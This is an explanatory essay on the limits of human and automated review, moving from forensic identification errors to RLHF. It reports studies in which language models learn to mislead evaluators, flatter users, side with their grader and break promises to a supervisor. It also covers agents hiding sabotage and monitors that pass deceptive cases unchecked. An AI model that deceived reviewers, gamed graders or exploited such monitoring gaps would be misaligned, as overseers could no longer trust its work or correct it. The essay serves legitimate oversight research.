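The experiment's error rate probably differs from the rate in real passport offices. Fraud is rare there, at perhaps one application in 400, and people tend to overlook things they seldom encounter. A reviewer who suspects fraud passes the case to a specialist examiner, so false alarms are checked again. No one rechecks a case when the reviewer overlooks a match, so the reviewer is the final safeguard against a fraudulent passport.

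### Arrests after a witness confirmed the wrong face

In a criminal investigation, the person who confirms a face match may be a witness rather than a trained examiner. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a frame of security video to the photo on his old driving licence. A security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself, then picked him out of six photos. Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face search had returned an old police photo of her, and the victim had picked her out of a photo line-up.

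The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States by January 2025. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not disclose that they used one. The number of searches is also unknown, so an error rate cannot be calculated from this count.

A photo line-up is supposed to test a suspicion that the police formed in some other way. If the suspect is innocent, he should look no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up. A face search defeats this test, because any innocent person it finds will look more like the culprit than almost anyone else in the database. If the witness picks that person, the choice rests on the same resemblance that the software found, and detectives who treat the two matches as separate evidence count that resemblance twice. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no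 longer arrest someone solely because a witness picked them from a line-up that followed a face search.

### What a second reviewer can add

The best-supported remedy is a second examination by someone who does not know the result of the first. Ulery and colleagues found that this would have caught all six false matches in their study, because other examiners who saw the same pairs did not declare a match. They add that the second examiner must not know that the first one declared a match, so a laboratory has to mix in cases with other outcomes. If it sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can infer the first result from the request.

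Second examiners are less likely to disagree with the first when they know what the first decided. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only study of this in firearms examination, where examiners judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study used real casework, so more disagreement does not prove more accuracy, but it does show that a second opinion depends partly on the first when the examiner knows it.

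The Inspector General was less sure that this had mattered in Mayfield's case. The FBI's second examiner knew the first one's conclusion, but the court's expert, who was not their colleague, made the same mistake. That is a weak reason for doubt, because the expert also knew the FBI's conclusion. Nobody tried a blind examination, so it is unclear whether one would have exposed the error.

Blind review also works less well on the most misleading matches that searches produce. On the harder of Koehler and Liu's two pairs, 28% of agencies declared a false match. If one agency had made that mistake, a second agency working blind would have repeated it about 28% of the time. The second review would catch nearly three quarters of the errors, which is useful but far from the perfect record in the study by Ulery and colleagues. To prevent the backward reasoning that misled the FBI, the Inspector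 General recommended that examiners record what they see in the latent print before they look at any candidate.

Adding a reviewer with different skills may help where adding another of the same kind does not. In 2018, Phillips and colleagues had face examiners and algorithms rate how likely two photos were to show the same person. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The theory of independently written programs predicts this result when different cases are difficult for the two methods.

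But that experiment used fixed pairs of photos, not search results. An algorithm that picks one face out of millions has already rated it as very similar, so running the same algorithm again as a check adds almost nothing. A different algorithm might help, provided it doesn't rate the same faces as similar.

The Spanish police examined the Madrid print independently of the FBI and used a different method. They did not use the tiny details on which the FBI relied, and after the April meeting their laboratory's director had three teams examine the print again and consulted an outside expert. They also answered to a different government, so an FBI unit chief could try to persuade them but could not overrule them. Inside the FBI, two more examiners had looked at the print informally in March. Both noticed parts that did not fit Mayfield, but neither had time to finish the comparison. One of them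 thought he might have mentioned his concerns in passing, but nobody had asked either of them for a formal opinion, and the identification went ahead.

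## Models trained on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to rate a language model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what people rated highly. This discourages mistakes that people notice but not those they overlook, and it encourages any mistake that makes an answer more convincing. The training can therefore select misleading answers, much as a fingerprint search turns up misleading matches because it picks the most similar prints out of millions.

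People are too slow to rate every answer during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings. If raters tend to overlook a kind of error, the reward model will probably overlook it too.

### Fewer errors, but a larger share gets through

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right, 300 contain obvious errors and 100 contain convincing errors. Reviewers approve 90% of both the right answers and those with convincing errors, but only 10% of those with obvious errors. Each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often reviewers approve it.

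| | Right answers | Obvious errors | Convincing errors | All errors | Errors approved | Miss rate on AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 300 | 100 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| After one round | 818 | 45 | 136 | 182 | 127 | 70% |
| After two rounds | 853 | 5 | 142 | 147 | 128 | 87% |

The model has improved, since it now makes 147 errors instead of 400. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but they now stop only 19 errors instead of 280, because training has already removed most of the errors they could catch. A company that trains a model on its reviewers' approval and then asks the same reviewers to check the model's answers is largely repeating the same check.

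The problem is worse if people prefer convincing errors to the truth, which can be unwelcome or full of qualifications. If reviewers approve only 80% of the right answers and everything else stays the same, errors fall to about 180 after two rounds but then rise to about 350 by the tenth, when nearly all of them are convincing.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the standard idealised description of RLHF, the probability of each possible answer changes as follows:

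**probability after training = probability before training × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z**

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. (The invented example fits this formula if the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is the number of rounds.) The change in how often a trait appears equals the covariance between the trait and e^(β × reward), divided by Z. So training makes sycophancy more common exactly when sycophantic answers have a higher average e^(β × reward) than other answers.

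Training only amplifies a model's existing tendency to agree with false beliefs, and it does so because the people who rated the answers were biased towards agreement. If the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, there is little to amplify. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreement than for correction, and that this predicted which way the model's behaviour would shift.

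The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This is a reasonable fix for a trait that developers can name and detect, but they cannot write a penalty for a kind of error that nobody has recognised.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an extreme case of this problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show for each sequence of actions it could take, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Most sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. One sequence might stop a thief and another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or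 tamper with the camera, but both videos would show a diamond on its pedestal.

To predict the second video correctly, the system must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in cases where they are unsure.

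This training could produce two very different reporters. The "direct translator" puts what the system represents into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
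| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when the camera has been hacked. People cannot label those cases correctly because the camera shows them a diamond, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. If the developers leave such cases out, both reporters get a perfect score. If they include some by mistake, the labels will be wrong and the human simulator will score higher. For example, if 50 of 10,000 labelled cases contain tampering that nobody noticed, the human simulator scores 100% and the direct translator 99.5%.

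A human simulator would be the worst possible model to pair with human review. Its wrong answers are exactly the ones a person with the same evidence would give, so that person would miss all of its errors.

### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for any plausible situation in which it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

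Some proposals try to get better labels. For example, a trusted person could secretly tamper with the vault, hack the camera, and then label the result, knowing what someone watching the video would miss. This would defeat a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an ideally thorough observer. Such an observer checks for every trick a human could think of but misses tricks that rely on physics no human knows.

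AI assistants could teach people this physics. Critics and debate are attempts to give reviewers that kind of help. But an assistant able to explain everything the vault system has learned might take far more computing power to train than the vault system. A more speculative idea is to have people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

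Other proposals penalise features that a human simulator would probably have:

- **Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty for complexity might favour the direct translator. But if the system represents the world in a vast and unfamiliar way, translation could be even more complex.
- **Computing time.** Looking up an answer that the system has already worked out should be quicker than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues found this more hopeful, but could not show that the direct translator would always be faster.
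- **Inconsistency.** Two break-ins might be almost identical except that the tampering is visible in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one would look suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that learns to keep its false answers consistent.

The centre then invited the public to propose solutions. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. It gave prizes to ideas that survived the counterexamples published so far, then described new counterexamples to the main types of proposal. For example, many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with a task, because true answers should be more useful than guesses about what a person would believe. But a reporter could also help by encoding useful information in its answers to questions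 that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. As in the vault, a system that reports its own beliefs and one that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true can behave identically throughout training, so behaviour alone gives no basis for preferring the honest one.

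The theorem rules out certainty, but good training could still usually produce honest systems. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking the deployed model for outputs that an ideal evaluator would approve. The proposal builds on evidence that models often have relevant knowledge they do not reliably express. For instance, they can estimate how likely their own answers are to be right. A model trained on judgements that improve with better oversight might extend that trend to an ideal evaluator. However, even the best evaluators in training can share a blind spot, and a model that only predicts their judgements would fit the training data as well as one that extends the trend.

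### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on real people, which used two tasks. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check it. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

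Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model based on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other used a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

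| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of incorrect answers that evaluators approved rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

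Wen and colleagues calculated these miss rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be due to the remaining errors falling on harder questions. People accepted more wrong answers to the same questions after training, which is evidence that training selected for errors reviewers miss, rather than that the questions were hard for both model and reviewer. The evaluators did not stop trying, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). The reading model argued more consistently and gave more persuasive evidence, while the wrong programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

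Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than chance. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. So examining a model's internal activity is not yet a dependable substitute for judging its answers, though the theorem by Friedl and colleagues does not rule it out.

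### A flaw in the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found when they tried to build on this work. The reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could not tell whether an answer was right. The language model saw only a small part of it during training, and in about 86–88% of cases that part did not contain enough information to determine the answer. A model trained under these conditions can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

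Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model and gave both models the full passage. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the old limits on what the models could read, the newer model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

The researchers did not repeat the other reading version or the tests with human evaluators. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in that experiment. The 18-point rise on programs is therefore the more reliable of the two results, although it comes from only ten evaluators.

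Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many developers cut off long texts in training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated human judges who have no time to check a long source. They maintained that the misleading behaviour was unintended. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper had mentioned neither the cut-off texts nor the withheld passage.

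The critics are right that the reading experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But both the original and the corrected results fit the explanation that training favours accuracy when the judge can recognise it and persuasion otherwise. A judge who has never seen the passage is an extreme case today, but a person supervising an AI system whose evidence or reasoning they cannot follow would be in a similar position.

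*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some further support, reporting that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%. In the Marketplace test, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements all became more common. But this measures the language of the answers, not whether anyone believed something false as a result.

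### Versions of o3 that sided with the grader

A model that pursues its grader's approval behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. To tell the two models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues created conflicts between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They tested versions of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, from four stages of a reinforcement learning run. Their grader was an automated program that scores answers, not a person.

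Højmark and colleagues trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In some documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. In others, the preferences were reversed. Neither style is better, so a model that switches styles to match the grader's supposed preference is probably following the grader. The researchers repeated the test with two other style choices, and with users or fictional European laws in place of OpenAI's leaders.

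On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was small or uncertain on two of the four main tests.

The team then tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task.

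| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested only that condition would have concluded that further training made the model more trustworthy. This is a milder form of the vault problem, because good behaviour under review is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it expects a different reward.

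Reading a model's written reasoning can help, since some versions of o3 openly discussed how to satisfy the grader. But it does not catch everything. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

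### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Selection by approval has also affected ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

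OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The trial with users was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. A model that had learned to win approval would likely do well on it.

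OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the measurements looked good. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

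Some of OpenAI's testers noticed a fault that the measurements missed, which counts against the claim that people cannot see the errors that matter. The company set their view aside. The testers had an advantage over users because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy, rather than by whether they enjoyed the conversation. A better test for sycophancy would have helped, and so would a rule that gave the testers' doubts more weight.

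The episode is weaker evidence that such reviewers are reliable. Testers who feel that something is slightly off have not identified the error, and OpenAI gives no figures for how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI has still promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

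OpenAI could also change or withdraw the update after release, so the release decision was not the final safeguard. By Sunday 27 April, it had seen enough from early use to change the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These changes limited how long the update could do harm but could not undo any impulsive decisions users had already made.

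## Lay raters checking a stronger model

AI developers often pay people recruited online to judge their models' output, and on many tasks the models are now more accurate than these raters. A less accurate rater can still help by being right where the model is wrong. Research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, has therefore tested whether lay raters and a stronger model do better together than the model alone. In medicine, mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed models alone, but physicians have knowledge that most raters lack.

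### Sending the doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked raters to check 1,918 sentences that an early version of Gemini had written in reply to real users. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae, in an answer about why some lakes are green. Three specially trained raters had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the right answer.

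A second AI system checked the same sentences. It split each one into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

This AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 lay raters were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time.

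The researchers then combined the two by routing. When the AI's confidence was above 62%, they used its verdict. For the other 280 sentences they used the human majority, which was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences. The gain from any such scheme is:

**gain in accuracy = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)**

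Here the gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points (30 sentences). People can therefore improve on a more accurate AI as long as its low confidence picks out the cases where they do better. On the remaining sentences, people would have lowered accuracy, since they were right on about 82% and the AI on about 92%. The true gain may be slightly smaller than 1.6 points, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to test it.

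Routing has a serious gap as a safeguard. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people. The AI was confident about the other 125, so its verdicts took effect unchecked and even perfect raters could not have caught the errors.

### Why showing the verdict backfired

The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 doubtful sentences, even though it was worse at judging them. They divided raters from the same pool, including some who had taken part in the first test, into ten groups. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the results for three of the groups, with each rater's verdicts counted individually:

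| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The other figures in the last row imply the 45%.)

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, raising the share of its errors that they missed from 38.5% to about 55%. Because the AI was wrong on two fifths of these sentences, the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Quotations were the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, because they helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

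The difference is probably due to how much work was left for the rater. It is easier to accept a verdict that comes with an argument than to work it out again. Raters who see only quotations must still decide what they prove, and may do so correctly even when the AI has misinterpreted them. For example, the AI might find the right page about a film but misread the release date, which a rater may then read correctly in the quotation. Raw search results did not help, so the AI's selection of quotations seems to have been useful even where its conclusion was not.

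Warnings did little to prevent deference. Raters saw notices in several places in the interface that the information could be misleading. Some groups also saw the AI's confidence, which was never above 62% on these sentences, and were told they could read it as the chance that the verdict was right. Raters who saw verdicts with this low confidence still did worse where the AI was wrong than raters who saw nothing from the AI. A verdict shown alone had no clear effect.

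Jain and colleagues also tested whether raters were not trying hard enough by offering some groups a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unaided raters with this incentive were right on 67.1% of the AI's errors, compared with 61.4% without it, so some of the original misses were due to lack of effort, not to a blind spot. But the bonus did not reduce deference. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the AI's errors than unaided raters.

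Neither figure is impressive, because the question was in effect yes-or-no. Someone tossing a coin would disagree with the AI on half of its errors, though also on half of its correct verdicts.

### Why the help stopped working

To use majority verdicts again, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, which raised combined accuracy to 91.3%. About 167 errors remained, and three quarters of them were the 125 confident AI errors that no rater saw.

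It is tempting to credit the quotations with the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the 89.3% came from an earlier round, and people who had taken part before could return for the later one, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their final round supports it. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The researchers compared several kinds of help at the same time, again sending only the doubtful sentences to people:

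| What the practised raters saw | Combined accuracy of people and AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The quotations now made almost no difference, and the full output lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

A likely explanation is that practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the quotations added little, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them. A company that tests an AI assistant on new staff could therefore keep using it long after it starts making their work worse.

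The unaided raters were ordinary people who became noticeably better at finding false statements through practice, which is also evidence that some human errors are not fixed blind spots. However, the answer key came from people too, and it may contain mistakes that the trained raters shared with everyone else.

### People caught 29% of GPT-5-mini's errors

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested whether routing would also work on other tasks. The study used 1,586 items from eight existing datasets, including stories, puzzles, science questions and conversations in which an AI system might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and three lay raters also answered each item. The study used the model's most common answer and the raters' majority answer.

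The researchers used 634 of the items to set their routing rules and the other 952 to test them. On the test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best way of combining them was right 69.3% of the time, a net gain of four items over the AI alone.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 390 | 85 |
| People wrong | 266 | 211 |

People were right on only 85 of the AI's 296 errors, or 29%. If the errors had been independent, people would have been right on about half, or 148. The 85 items make up 8.9% of the total, so a perfect router, which always picked the right answer if either side had it, would have reached 77.8% accuracy. Letting people overrule the AI whenever they disagreed would have corrected those 85 errors but replaced 266 right answers with wrong ones.

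Much of the overlap arises because some datasets are hard for both people and the AI. The next table, calculated from Xu and colleagues' reported results, shows how often people would have been right where the AI was wrong if their errors had been independent of the AI's within each dataset.

| Dataset | Items | People's accuracy | AI errors | People right on AI errors, if independent | People right on AI errors, actual |
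|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (factual questions) | 180 | 69% | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| QuALITY (questions about long stories) | 180 | 61% | 35 | 21 | 16 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 232 | 30% | 89 | 26 | 16 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44% | 28 | 12 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 88 | 13% | 71 | 9 | 5 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83% | 11 | 9 | 7 |
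| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42% | 27 | 11 | 14 |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73% | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 952 | 50% | 296 | 114 | 85 |

BIG-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam contain a third of the items but more than half of the AI's errors. People were right on only a quarter of the items in these two datasets, so their overall accuracy of 49.9% is a poor guide to how they would do where the AI fails. Calculating the number expected under independence separately for each dataset lowers it from 148 to 114, which accounts for slightly more than half of the gap between 148 and 85. The rest of the gap arises because people and the AI tended to fail on the same items within datasets.

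An organisation that uses AI for just one of these tasks would face the overlap between human and AI errors on that task. The 29% figure is therefore too pessimistic for factual questions, where people were right on 11 of the AI's 24 errors, and too optimistic for Humanity's Last Exam, where they were right on 5 of 71.

The overlap may also come from the tools participants used, rather than from difficulty. They could look things up on the internet and with other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. If some of them repeated a chatbot's mistakes, their errors would resemble GPT-5-mini's.

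### Different blind spots for deception

SHADE-Arena is the only dataset in which people did better on the cases the AI got wrong than would be expected if the two made errors independently. It contains records of AI agents doing office tasks, and some of the agents also had secret instructions to cause harm. People tended to notice actions that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulation on social media, while the AI more often noticed sabotage hidden in routine work, such as a payment of the wrong amount.

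The pattern was similar in Hidden Agenda, where an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to do something unsafe. People caught attempts to coax out a researcher's email address, and GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links disguised as educational resources. This supports the reply that reviewers with different strengths can catch each other's mistakes, although the two datasets contain only 21 cases that the AI rater got wrong and people got right.

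The SHADE-Arena result also depends on questionable labels. Agents were labelled deceptive only if they succeeded in their secret task. Shi and colleagues, who used the same dataset in a later study, read one record in which people were marked wrong for following a model's "suspicious" verdict. The record did contain the data theft the model had described. Likewise, some of the 14 successes may be cases in which people overlooked a failed sabotage attempt and were marked right.

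### Why the AI's confidence was a poor guide

Routing sent only 9 of the 85 items on which people could have corrected the AI to people. The AI's average confidence, after statistical adjustment, shows why:

| Who was right | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|
| Both | 81% |
| Only the AI | 77% |
| Only people | 65% |
| Neither | 52% |

The AI was least confident about questions that people could not answer either. A low threshold mostly sends people questions they cannot answer, while a high one also sends them many that the AI would have answered correctly. Even if Xu and colleagues had used the correct answers to choose the threshold, the combination of AI and people would have reached only 69.5%.

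On the three deception datasets, the AI's confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A standard test is to pick one right and one wrong answer at random and check how often the AI is more confident in the right one. This happened about 80% of the time across all the study's items, but only about 50% of the time on the deception datasets, which is no better than chance. The researchers tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting confidence, and all of them failed in this way.

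Adjusting the AI's reported confidence cannot solve the problem. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence in every answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its developers could change every 90% to 60%, which would make the figure accurate on average, but they still couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

Using routing to catch deceptive AI has an important weakness. If an agent fools the AI that monitors it, the monitor may classify the case as safe with high confidence, and then no person will see it.

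### Splitting questions into subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the 191 items the AI was least sure about, and tested the results on 122 of them. One kind showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the AI had got right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on its errors, though the smaller rise could be chance. The researchers call this overreliance, because people still adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. But they did no worse on the AI's errors than unaided raters, whereas Jain's raters did worse when they saw the reasoning and verdicts. One reason may be that the second suggestion was sometimes right.

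The other kind of help was decomposition, which splits a hard judgement into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini divided each item into an average of about nine subtasks and answered each one. People had to supply their own answer when the model's confidence was below 80%, and they could also correct its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

| Dataset | Items tested | Unaided people right | Right with subtasks |
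|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 |

The method gained 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but lost 42 on GPQA Diamond. The three gains together amount to only eight items.

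FACTS Search is the best evidence that smaller questions can help. Many of its questions combine separate facts, such as which politician joined a council in the year of two other events. People can look up each fact separately, and they answered almost half of the subtasks. The combined answers were right on 11 of 20 questions, compared with 9 for people alone and 6 for the AI alone. The gain on QuALITY had little to do with human judgement, because only 0.5% of the subtasks went to people and the final score of 10 was the same as the AI's score alone.

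The graduate-level science questions did not split well into subtasks. Many required an answer that met several conditions at once, such as a molecule that fits both a measured spectrum and a particular symmetry. On some questions, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked people nothing and still got the final answer wrong.

The failure on deception was the most complete. People had to judge whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious, but GPT-5-mini split the conversation's topic into subtasks instead. When a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a gardening lesson, the subtasks covered weeds, ground cover and how to keep cats away. When an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, the 14 subtasks covered matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and none went to a person. Neither case had a subtask about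 whether the tutor or the agent was behaving suspiciously.

GPT-5-mini alone had been right on 14 of these 17 items, so splitting them lost a judgement that the AI could already make. The people who answered the subtasks didn't cause the errors, because they were never asked the question that mattered. Whoever splits a task decides what reviewers will look at, and here the AI did the splitting.

### Newer models and the same difficulty

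Shi and colleagues tested a redesigned version of the method with Gemini 3 Flash. The model had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask related to it. This seems to have prevented the total failure on deception. On SHADE-Arena, accuracy was 72% with subtasks and about 61% for unaided people, but Gemini alone also scored 72%.

The new version had a different weakness. Across the study's eight datasets, people who worked through subtasks were right on 21.8% of the items Gemini got wrong, while unaided people were right on 36.2%. In one case, raters chose the better of two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. Gemini had already answered the subtasks, each time in favour of the second reply. The three raters who saw those answers chose the second reply, while three unaided raters chose the first, which was the better one according to the answer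 key. Working through subtasks can look like careful deliberation even when each answer only repeats the model's original judgment.

Help from an AI that lacked the necessary information hurt accuracy even more. On factual questions, raters who saw candidate answers from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without web search scored 26 points lower in accuracy than unaided raters. Participants were not randomly assigned, so differences between the groups may explain part of this gap.

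Routing did not solve the problem either. A perfect router would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers, and each time picked the routing rule that was most accurate on the test items. Even with this advantage, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two sources alone.

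Yet people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was more accurate overall. This favours a human reviewer over a second, similar model.

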